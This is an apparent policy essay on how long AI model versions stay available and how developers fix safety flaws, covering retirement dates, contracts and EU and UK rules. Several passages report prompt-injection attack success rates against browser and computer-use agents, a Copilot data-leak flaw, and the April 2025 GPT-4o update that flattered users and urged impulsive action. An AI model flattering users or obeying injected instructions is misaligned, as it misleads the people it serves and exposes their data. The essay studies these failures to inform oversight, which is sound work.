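Google has often postponed individual shutdown dates. One customer's post, *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, gives 31 March 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Google kept the model running until 1 June. Google Cloud was due to remove Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 17 June 2026 but moved the date to 16 October.

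The same two models ended with less warning on the Gemini API. On 18 September 2026, Google said its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, Google said it would send requests for both models to newer ones from 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Customers had 29 days to prepare, and some had to change their software because the newer models accept different settings.

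The companies' explanations suggest why they are reluctant to promise more. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and Google gave the same reason for closing the 2.5 models to new users. A hosted model takes up the developer's computers for as long as it stays available, even if nobody is working on fixes, so a promise to keep it available longer is expensive. A camera, by contrast, costs its maker almost nothing to keep running because it runs in its owner's home.

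### How long models have lasted

A published minimum could become the usual lifetime if companies keep their promise and do no more. These eight models show how much lifetimes have varied:

| Model | Service | Released | Ended | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first version | OpenAI | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
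| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google Cloud | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | Google Cloud | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini API | August 2026 | October 2026 | 8 weeks |

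The release dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from their version names and may be off by a couple of weeks. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's version name contains the date 1 October 2025, but its earliest retirement date implies that it launched on 15 October.

The lifespans of Anthropic's recent models cluster around one figure, unlike those of the eight models. The four Claude models with version dates from February to June 2024 lasted between 16 and 25 months. Of the seven dated from October 2024 to September 2025, six lasted between 12 and 14 months and the other lasted 16. Anthropic sent the retirement notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 one year and one day after its version date, and retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly one year after its version date.

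The one-year minimum probably did not cause the drop, because Anthropic already had that minimum in 2024, when its models lasted much longer. It has since released new models more often, and these need the same computers as the old ones. Without the minimum, a Claude model might now be available for less than a year.

A model's lifetime can be short when its developer has not committed to one, as with two recent Google models. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Gemini API on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price due to last until the end of December. On 8 October, it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 1 December, it announced that it would also redirect all requests for Gemini 4 Argon two weeks later, when Argon would be nine weeks old.

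Customers' software usually keeps working after such a switch because the old name is an alias, which the developer can point to a newer model. But a customer that had tested its assistant on Gemini 3.7 Flash was suddenly running a model it might never have tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash also ended earlier on this service than on Google Cloud, which still listed it as supported in mid-November.

OpenAI's models weaken the argument that publishing a minimum lifetime makes models last longer. OpenAI promises no minimum, yet its two models in the table lasted 29 and 22 months. GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026 after 16 months, still longer than most recent Claude models have lasted.

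## What a safety fix is when the weights stay fixed

Under its policy of fixed weights, Microsoft can issue security patches, which don't change a model's answers, or retire the model early. If someone found a prompt that got a model to explain how to make a poison, neither step would correct the answer and keep the model available. Whether a developer can correct the answer without withdrawing the model depends on where it makes the fix.

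### Why customers want a model that doesn't change

Before launching its assistant, the online shop in the earlier example might test it on 500 customer questions and adjust the instructions it gives the model until 490 of the answers are right. Any later change to the model could undo some of that work.

Moving to a safer version can also break software. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a customer changes the "temperature" setting, which controls how much answers vary. A shop that relied on this setting would have to rewrite part of its software before it could get any safety improvement in the newer model.

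On its standard services, Microsoft lets customers choose when to accept a new model version: as soon as it becomes the default, only when the old one retires, or never. With the last option, the customer's service stops working on the retirement date. Customers who reserve computing capacity have to switch versions themselves.

The shop would presumably welcome a change that stopped the dangerous answer and left its 490 good ones unchanged. But developers can't be sure a change to the model will have only the effect they want.

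### Where a developer can make a fix

The most complete repairs are to the ordinary software around a model, which controls the data it can read and the actions it can take. If that software gives a store's assistant only the logged-in customer's orders, no prompt can make it reveal anyone else's. In May 2026, Anthropic said it was working on a broader repair to the permission requests in Claude Code, its programming assistant, because researchers kept finding ways around them. Such software can't stop a model from giving dangerous advice it learned in training.

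Filters, often called classifiers, can block some of that advice. They are programs separate from the model that check requests and answers, and Anthropic updates its own as it learns how people use its models. The same weights can therefore come with different protection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, and only Fable has the extra ones that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

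A stricter filter stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for earlier models and accepted more mistaken refusals. If a developer tightened a filter, a biology teacher could get a refusal to a question the model had answered the day before, even though the weights are the same.

Developers can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This change is fast, but it may not reach business customers, who usually write their own system prompts. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without them. A determined attacker may still get past such instructions, because they only influence the model.

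Retraining changes the weights and can make the model itself less likely to misbehave. It also creates a new version, which may differ in other ways. Customers don't get the improvement until they switch to that version.

Withdrawing a model removes the weakness but also ends the service. A rollback, in which the developer returns to an earlier version, is less disruptive but works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same weakness.

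| Fix | Customer on a dated version | Customer on an alias | Someone running an open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's software | Yes, if their service uses it | Yes, if their service uses it | Only if they install it |
| Filters | Yes, if the developer applies them to the API | Yes, if the developer applies them to the API | Only if they run them |
| Developer's instructions | Only if their service uses them | Only if their service uses them | Only if they copy them |
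| Retraining | No, until they switch | Yes, once the developer moves the alias | Only if they download the new version |
| Withdrawal | Yes, and requests fail | Yes, and requests may go to another model | No |

Customers can't always tell from a model's name which column they are in. The name claude-opus-4-5 has no date, but Anthropic lists it as another name for the version dated 1 November 2025, and the two retire together. Anthropic's newer models have no date in their names.

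For open-weight models, every repair depends on the person running the copy. A hospital running a copy on its own computers has good reason to install a safer version, and with enough skill it could retrain the copy itself. Someone who uses a copy to write fraudulent emails has no reason to install the safer version and can switch off any filters. A developer's promise to release fixes for an open-weight model would therefore help careful users but do little to protect other people from misuse.

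Even careful users need to hear about a fix. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns a public reference number (a CVE) to important security flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to fix. It generally doesn't do so for flaws on its own servers, so customers of a hosted service may never learn that a flaw existed. The policy excludes faults in a model's behaviour, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules) would not get a number.

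### The faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of these fixes within days when an update made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
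| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning all users to the previous version |
| About Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, which took around 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed explanation |

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal limiting flattery.

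OpenAI's checks had missed the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. A developer that retrains a model to repair one weakness could introduce another in the same way.

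The new instructions reduced much of the harm within hours, and the rollback removed the faulty version about two days after OpenAI recognised the problem. OpenAI could act this quickly because the fault was new. If GPT-4o had flattered users since its launch in May 2024, OpenAI would have had no sound version to restore and would have had to train one.

For ChatGPT users, the name GPT-4o worked like an alias. OpenAI had made five major updates under that name in a year, and it didn't announce the faulty one in advance. Users therefore received both the fault and the repair without doing anything. A business on a dated version would avoid such an update, but it would wait longer for a repair that needed new weights.

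### A flaw in Microsoft's office assistant

Repairs to a deployed assistant can take much longer. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other office programs, and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker could have used the flaw to obtain confidential information. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, rates it critical, with a score of 9.3.

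Microsoft tried to fix the Copilot flaw in April but found related problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. It had repaired the flaw by 11 June, when Aim published its findings. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called five months very long for such a repair. He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

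Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers didn't need to do anything. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* notes that Microsoft published the security notice only for transparency. Customers couldn't have judged how quickly Microsoft was repairing the flaw, because Aim kept it confidential until Microsoft had finished.

If Microsoft had promised a 30-day fix time, like the example on the German label, the deadline would have passed by early March. With a 100-day promise, people might have argued about whether the incomplete April fix met the deadline.

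Even the final repair fixed only part of the problem. Goldman reports that Gruss considers AI agents (assistants that can act on a user's behalf) vulnerable because they process trusted instructions and untrusted material together. Gruss thinks a lasting solution requires either a new design that separates the two or added controls around the model.

### How much of a weakness a fix removes

A patch can stop a camera from accepting "1234" as a password, and anyone can check that it worked. An attack on an AI model may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, so developers often report attack success rates. Many of these figures concern prompt injection, in which an outsider's text gets a model to act against its user's wishes.

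Anthropic published such figures for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 in the model's system card, the report on its abilities and safety tests. Attackers tried to hijack the model while it used a web browser. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports, compared with 0.5% with safeguards. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attempt succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

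The safeguards cut successful attacks by about 98%, but one attempt in 200 still worked. If an assistant faced 10,000 such attempts a day, about 50 would succeed instead of 3,150. A developer could reasonably call this a fix, but customers whose data leaked in the remaining attacks might disagree.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

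1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 139th attempt if each attempt has a 0.5% chance and the attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would have raised that to 79%. According to VentureBeat, the rate was 78.6% after 200, so the model seems to have resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

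The setting matters just as much. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards. A single percentage therefore means little unless the developer also states what the model was doing and how many attempts the attacker had.

Earlier tests by Anthropic help to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new safeguards. An automated attacker that adapted its approach had 100 attempts in each environment. The percentages are the share of attacks that succeeded against models using a web browser:

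| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Keeping Sonnet 4 and improving the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, while switching to the newer Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards would have cut it only to 7.6%. In this case, the developer could fix most of the weakness without changing the weights. But Anthropic built these safeguards for its own browser extension, so a company with its own browsing assistant would need to know whether they also applied to its service.

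Newer models have done better still. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real-world situations, the model could still fail in about 2% of them. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI has said that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

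### What developers promise when someone reports a flaw

The time taken to fix a flaw has to be counted from some event, usually a report from an outside researcher. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, and Anthropic promises to do so. Neither sets a deadline for the repair. Anthropic commits to acting "promptly" and "to the extent feasible", while Microsoft refers to "timely" security updates in its guide to rating AI flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes Google's rewards for reporting flaws but mentions no repair deadline.

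The companies also differ in which reports they accept. OpenAI (2026) launched a separate reward programme in March for safety problems that don't count as security flaws, and Anthropic has one for weaknesses in its filters.

| Company | Accepts | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, and hijacking of its agents if the attack works at least half the time | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private programmes |
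| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure, code and filters | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, which researchers can report by email |
| Microsoft | Attacks that expose data or misuse someone's account, and some harmful content | Extracting a service's system prompt |
| Google | Attacks that leak data or change someone's account | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems, which users can report within the product |

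These are mostly limits on what earns a reward, so a company may still fix a flaw it excludes. But a fix time that covered only accepted reports would miss much of what people mean by AI safety. It could also miss serious attacks that don't work reliably. For example, a hijacking method that succeeds three times in ten falls short of OpenAI's 50% threshold, although an attacker could repeat it.

Microsoft rates the severity of prompt injections but not of harmful content. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can take someone's data without the victim doing anything, and as important if the victim has to click on something. Without severity ratings for harmful content, it couldn't easily set shorter deadlines for the worst cases.

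Some of the exclusions depend on whether a definite fix exists. OpenAI will consider rewarding other safety flaws if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, similarly reserves the term "security vulnerability" in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for flaws with a specific and feasible technical fix. It counts a few severe safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks that work on almost any request, but classes most problems with a model's behaviour as "behavioral flaws".

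Too many reports could make even the three-day reply hard to keep. Markovic (2026) writes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports about its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Longpre and Appel (2025) observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers also often keep real flaws to themselves, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They propose a standard report and a coordination centre that would pass it to every company affected. Without something like this, the fix time would never start at companies that were not told about the flaw.

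### What a promised fix time could mean

For flaws in ordinary software, a fix time could mean the same for an AI developer as for a camera maker. Anthropic already sets deadlines for publishing details of flaws that its own tools find in other people's software, which puts pressure on the makers to fix them. The current deadline is 90 days. For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and makers working on a fix can ask for more time. Anthropic promises no comparable deadline for repairing its own products.

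A promise to fix every jailbreak within 30 days would be much harder to judge. The developer could block the exact prompt that was reported while a slightly different one still worked. It could also tighten a filter enough to stop the attack but block many harmless requests too.

A developer could instead promise that, within 30 days, a reported attack and close variations on it will succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts. It would have to say how many attempts the test allows and how many harmless requests the repaired system refuses. Somebody would also have to set a common test, because current figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks OpenAI already knew, on one part of the product, and reported a resistance score instead of the attackers' success rate.

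A company could also promise separate times for the first protective measure and the full repair. OpenAI gave GPT-4o new instructions within a day of recognising the problem, and the rollback took about another day. Microsoft took about three months to make its first attempt at fixing Copilot and five to complete the repair.

A developer that promises a fix time would also have to say which model versions it covers. Otherwise it could repair its newest model in a week and truthfully advertise a seven-day fix time, while an online shop's assistant kept running on an older version with the same weakness.

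## How enterprise buyers differ from consumers

Businesses can keep access to an AI model for almost a year after consumers lose it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but businesses that use certain versions through the API can keep them until January 2027. The gap partly reflects how much each customer has built on the model, which also affects how valuable a support end date would be to them.

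### One model, several end dates

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users had no notice period and lost GPT-4o as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. API customers kept GPT-4o. Many ChatGPT users complained, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

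On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had used their complaints to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That could still be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The percentage may also understate GPT-4o's popularity. Only paying users had been able to choose it since August 2025, so if OpenAI counted free users too, the share was higher among people who had the choice.

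Organisations on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans got seven more weeks of access to GPT-4o, but only in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, chats and custom GPTs then moved to newer models automatically. API customers had to switch models themselves.

| Customer | Last day of GPT-4o | Notice | Afterwards |
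|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 13 February 2026 | 15 days | Chats move to a newer model |
| API customers using the alias chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | 91 days | Requests fail |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, in custom GPTs | 3 April 2026 | 64 days at most | Custom GPTs move to a newer model |
| API customers using the first dated version | 23 October 2026 | 184 days | Requests fail |
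| API customers using later dated versions | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | Requests fail |

The gap is even wider for GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in March 2026, less than four months after its version date, but will keep it in the API until April 2027.

Businesses do not always keep a model longer than consumers, however. VentureBeat reported that in July 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 Preview from its API while ChatGPT subscribers could still select it. A business that gets a model through another company's product may also get little warning. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave customers of Copilot, its programming assistant, 25 days' notice that GPT-4.1 would be removed on 1 June, although the model remains in OpenAI's API until January 2027.

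### Why the date matters more to a hospital

A ChatGPT subscriber who dislikes a new model can cancel at the end of the month and has no software to rewrite. OpenAI can apply a safety fix for all ChatGPT users at once. Subscribers therefore have good reason to care whether OpenAI maintains ChatGPT, but less reason to care how long it will keep fixing any one model version.

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o did care about one version, but mostly for its warmth and style. OpenAI had said that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A promise of safety fixes would not have met the campaigners' demand, and some fixes might have removed what they liked. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, some campaigners tried to recreate the model through the API. Anyone who succeeded could miss safety changes that OpenAI makes only in ChatGPT.

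A hospital or bank may depend on one model version because it has checked that version's work. Suppose a hospital spends four months and €60,000 checking that a new version summarises patients' records accurately. If the developer retires the version 12 months after launch, the hospital gets at most eight months of use, and the checks cost €7,500 per month of use. If the version lasts 24 months, the hospital gets up to 20 months of use, and the checks cost €3,000 per month.

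That calculation needs only a retirement date. But a researcher might discover that instructions hidden in a patient's record can change the summary. If the only repair is in a newer version, the hospital has to either keep using a version with a known weakness or spend another four months checking the new one. With a support end date, the hospital would know in advance how long it could rely on the version it has already checked, at least for weaknesses that filters or other surrounding software can fix. It would also want a warning before each change, because a stricter filter might start refusing medical questions.

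Many small firms have a business's dependence on a model and a consumer's bargaining power:

| | ChatGPT subscriber | Small firm on standard terms | Large company with its own contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the version? | Only from the current menu | Yes, unless its software supplier chooses | Yes |
| How does it pay? | Usually monthly | Usually by use, sometimes in advance | Often with a minimum commitment |
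| Can it test a replacement? | By trying it out | Yes, if it has the time and skill | Yes, often with specialist staff |
| Can it negotiate? | No | Rarely | Often |
| Who does the work of switching? | Mostly the developer | The firm or its software supplier | The company |

### What a business can get in a contract

No published survey appears to have measured what businesses would pay for a support end date on an AI model. Contracts are better evidence of the terms businesses can already get.

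A business customer can accept OpenAI's standard terms, the Services Agreement of May 2025, by clicking "I agree" or by using the service. Under these terms, OpenAI does not guarantee that it will correct defects. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. The hospital in the example needs four months to check a model, so it could not find out in five days whether the changed service was still good enough.

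Leaving can also be expensive, because a customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount must generally pay the rest as soon as the agreement ends. A company that committed to $120,000 for the year and left after paying $40,000 could owe the other $80,000. A customer that terminates "for cause" is exempt, but it is unclear whether leaving over a reduced service would count.

OpenAI also generally limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An online shop that pays $450 a month could recover at most $5,400, even if an unfixed security flaw cost it far more.

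OpenAI warrants in its standard terms that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer might argue that this covers the notice periods in OpenAI's online documentation, including the six months that most API models are supposed to get. If that argument succeeded, customers might also be able to enforce a support end date published in the same place, without any new law.

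Large customers can ask for better terms. According to a summary in *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the customer's order form prevails if it conflicts with the standard terms. A bank could therefore have a support end date or a fix time written into its order form if OpenAI agreed. Under an older contract from Carahsoft, which sells technology to US government agencies, later changes to OpenAI's policies generally do not bind the customer unless it accepts them in writing. The clause covers rules for using the service, not repairs to models, but it shows that OpenAI will limit its freedom to change terms for some buyers.

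In some cases, OpenAI lets customers reserve capacity for a retired model. This would give the hospital more time to check a replacement, but the hospital would have to negotiate any repairs separately.

### The British code for business software

Britain's device rule covers only consumer products, but the government has published voluntary standards for software sold to businesses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Software Security Code of Practice*, updated in January 2026, says sellers should tell customers what level of support they provide and give at least one year's notice before it ends. They should also publish a process for reporting vulnerabilities and provide timely security updates.

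According to the law firm Slaughter and May, sellers should provide security fixes as standard, not as a premium feature, for a "reasonable" support period, and should have a policy stating how long that period is. The code therefore recommends much of what a disclosure rule would require, but it leaves sellers and buyers to define "reasonable" and "timely".

The code covers software services as well as installed programs, so it appears to include AI models that businesses use through an API. AI developers would have to change their practices considerably to follow it. For the versions of GPT-4o that shut down on 14 January 2027, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 14 January 2026, nine months earlier than it did. Most recent Claude models have lasted little more than a year, so Anthropic would have had to announce a firm end date almost as soon as it released each one. Microsoft comes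 closest by setting a retirement date 18 months after launch, but a customer who starts using a model in its tenth month has only eight months left.

The code is voluntary, so developers can ignore it, but customers can use it in negotiations. The government provides a self-assessment form that sellers can share with buyers and is developing a certification scheme. A bank could ask an AI developer for the completed form and then insist on a year's notice in the contract. A small firm could ask for the same form but would have little leverage if the developer refused.

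### Small firms that sign up online

Some small firms may not know which model they depend on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for people who run websites, warns that a chatbot or website plugin set up in 2024 or 2025 may still use GPT-4o mini. The model's name may be in the site's database rather than its code, so a search of the code could miss it. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire. If a plugin runs on its maker's OpenAI account, the email presumably goes to the maker, and the firm finds out only if the maker passes it on.

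The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less for the same amount of text, but it reasons before answering unless the customer changes the settings. Digital Matters warns that this can raise the total cost, slow down answers and break older plugins.

Even if a replacement model is cheaper to run, the savings may not cover the cost of switching. In November 2025, VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and GPT-5.1 cost $1.25. Both cost $10 per million tokens of output. A shop that used 100 million tokens of input and 20 million of output a month would pay $450 with GPT-4o and $325 with GPT-5.1, a saving of $125. If testing the new model cost $2,000, the shop would need 16 months to recover the money, and GPT-5.1 will itself shut down less than 17 months after its version date.

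Firms that have trained their own version of a model can lose more. OpenAI shuts these versions down on the same day as the model they are based on. It is also closing its self-service training system, and says that from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to train new versions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down eight days later, so a firm with its own version of either will have to do without a custom model or train a new one elsewhere.

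Customers complained about such losses in *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the long list of shutdowns that OpenAI announced in April 2026. One said that many customers had spent a lot of time adapting models that OpenAI was now shutting down. Another compiled a machine-readable table of shutdown dates, partly because OpenAI's list was unclear about which aliases would stop working. A third planned to switch to Mistral, a French developer, or to Chinese or open-source models. People who post in such threads are more likely than other customers to be angry, and they may not follow through. But their replies suggest that losing a model can make a customer consider longevity when choosing the next supplier.

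A customer that chose an open model would gain control over when to stop using a version, but it would have to install safety fixes itself, which a small firm may be poorly equipped to do.

### Do business buyers need a disclosure rule?

Businesses arguably don't need mandatory disclosure of support end dates, because they can ask about support before signing and AI developers already publish retirement dates without a legal duty to do so. A bank with lawyers and a large budget may get a better promise than any standard statement would contain. If it signs without asking how long the developer will repair the model, there is little reason for the law to protect it.

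This argument is much weaker for a firm with ten employees. It can read the standard terms, but it probably can't change them, and the developer may not answer its questions. It also can't learn much from what larger customers have negotiated. Under OpenAI's standard terms, neither side may make public statements about the agreement without the other's written permission. If a bank negotiated a 30-day fix time, other customers might never know that OpenAI had agreed to one.

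Small firms could still benefit from the bank's contract without knowing about it. If OpenAI repaired a filter for the bank, every API customer protected by the same filter would get the fix, unless OpenAI made the repair only on capacity reserved for the bank.

A standard support end date would also make developers easier to compare. The website endoflife.date collects end dates for software, but in late November 2026 it listed OpenAI's newest models as supported and gave no end date. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) puts deadlines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into one checklist. Sites like these already do some of this comparison for small firms, and they could add support end dates if developers published them in the same form. Plugin makers could then show their customers the date for whichever model a plugin uses.

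But publishing a date would not give small firms more bargaining power. A developer could state that it guarantees no fixes for any version and still offer a bank two years of support in a private contract. The customers with the most influence would then have little reason to push for a better public promise.

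## What a disclosure rule for AI models could require

From December 2027, suppliers of some high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to state how long each system should last and what maintenance it needs. No other known AI law comes closer to requiring a support end date. The duty covers finished systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the models they run on.

### How far existing law goes

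The lifetime duty is part of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, organisations that use a high-risk system must receive instructions that state its "expected lifetime". The instructions must also state what maintenance the system needs to work properly, including software updates, and how often it needs it. The expected lifetime is only a forecast. The article does not require the supplier to provide updates throughout that lifetime, and it does not ask for a fix time.

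The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as the law firm Cooley explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, the date is 2 August 2028. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, and Anthropic could retire it before either date.

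A system's expected lifetime may also be much longer than its model's. Suppose a company states that its recruitment software will last five years, and each model it uses is available for 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. The company will need at least five successive models and will have to retest the software after every change. Article 13 does not specifically require the company to tell customers when the current model retires.

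The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what a developer must tell companies that build on its model. This includes the release date, licence and acceptable uses, but not a retirement date, support end date or time frame for fixes. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI plans to shut down its last versions of GPT-4o more than six months before that deadline.

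Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts, including Nuria Oliver, Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, drafted for the European Commission. The code's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for a model's first release, its EU release and the energy used to train it, but no field for when the model will be retired or when fixes will stop.

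The code goes further for the most advanced models. Developers that sign it promise to monitor such a model until they retire it and to use appropriate safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle". This comes close to promising safety fixes until then, but only for "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harms to public health or security. A prompt that reveals an online shop's customer orders would probably not count. The promise also focuses on the versions that create most of the risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used, so a shop using an old version with few other users may get less protection.

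The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities but not for repairing the cause. A developer has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. As long as it sent those updates, it could leave the cause unrepaired for a year without missing a deadline, and a camera maker could do much the same under the British device rule.

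Signatories of the code promise to give companies that build high-risk systems the extra information they need to understand a model's limitations and comply with the AI Act, normally within 14 days of a request. The recruitment company could use this promise to ask when the model will retire, arguing that it can't state its software's expected lifetime without knowing. The developer might reply that the date is confidential or that the company can switch models. Even if the company got the date, other customers would not see it.

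| Rule | Binding? | Applies to | What suppliers must or should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | Expected lifetime and maintenance |
| AI Act, Annex XII | Yes | General-purpose models, except many open-source ones | Release date, but no end date |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | No | Developers that sign it | Release dates, but no end date |
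| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mainly from December 2027 | Connected products, but generally not hosted models | Support end date |
| UK code for business software | No | Software sold to businesses | Level of support, with a year's notice before it ends |

None of the binding rules in the table requires the developer of a hosted model to publish a support end date. US law on deceptive claims could apply to a developer that published a date and then ignored it. FTC staff have argued that leaving out the date can also be deceptive, but they were discussing connected devices.

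### A sample label

This label is an illustration. It describes an imaginary model, Heron 2, which customers can download or use through an API.

| Heron 2, version of 1 March 2027 | ILLUSTRATION ONLY |
|---|---|
| Where the promises apply | The developer's API and two named cloud platforms |
| Earliest retirement date | 1 September 2028 |
| Safeguards updated until | 1 June 2028 |
| Serious reports | Reply within 3 working days, protection within 30 days |
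| Notice before withdrawal | 6 months, except in a safety emergency |
| Downloaded copies | Safer versions available until 1 June 2028. The developer cannot update or withdraw existing copies |

The label lists the cloud platforms because they may keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. If the developer promises fixes only on its own API, customers who use the model elsewhere need to know that.

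Customers can use the earliest retirement date to judge how long they can build on Heron 2. A regulator could check that Heron 2 stays available until then by sending it a request every week, but getting a reply would not prove that the reply came from Heron 2. Google, for example, redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model after eight weeks. The regulator would therefore also need access to records showing which version answered.

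Heron 2 stops getting new safeguards three months before the earliest date it can be retired. A customer who reads only the retirement date would not know this. With the label, the customer can choose to switch by June or accept three months without a promise of fixes.

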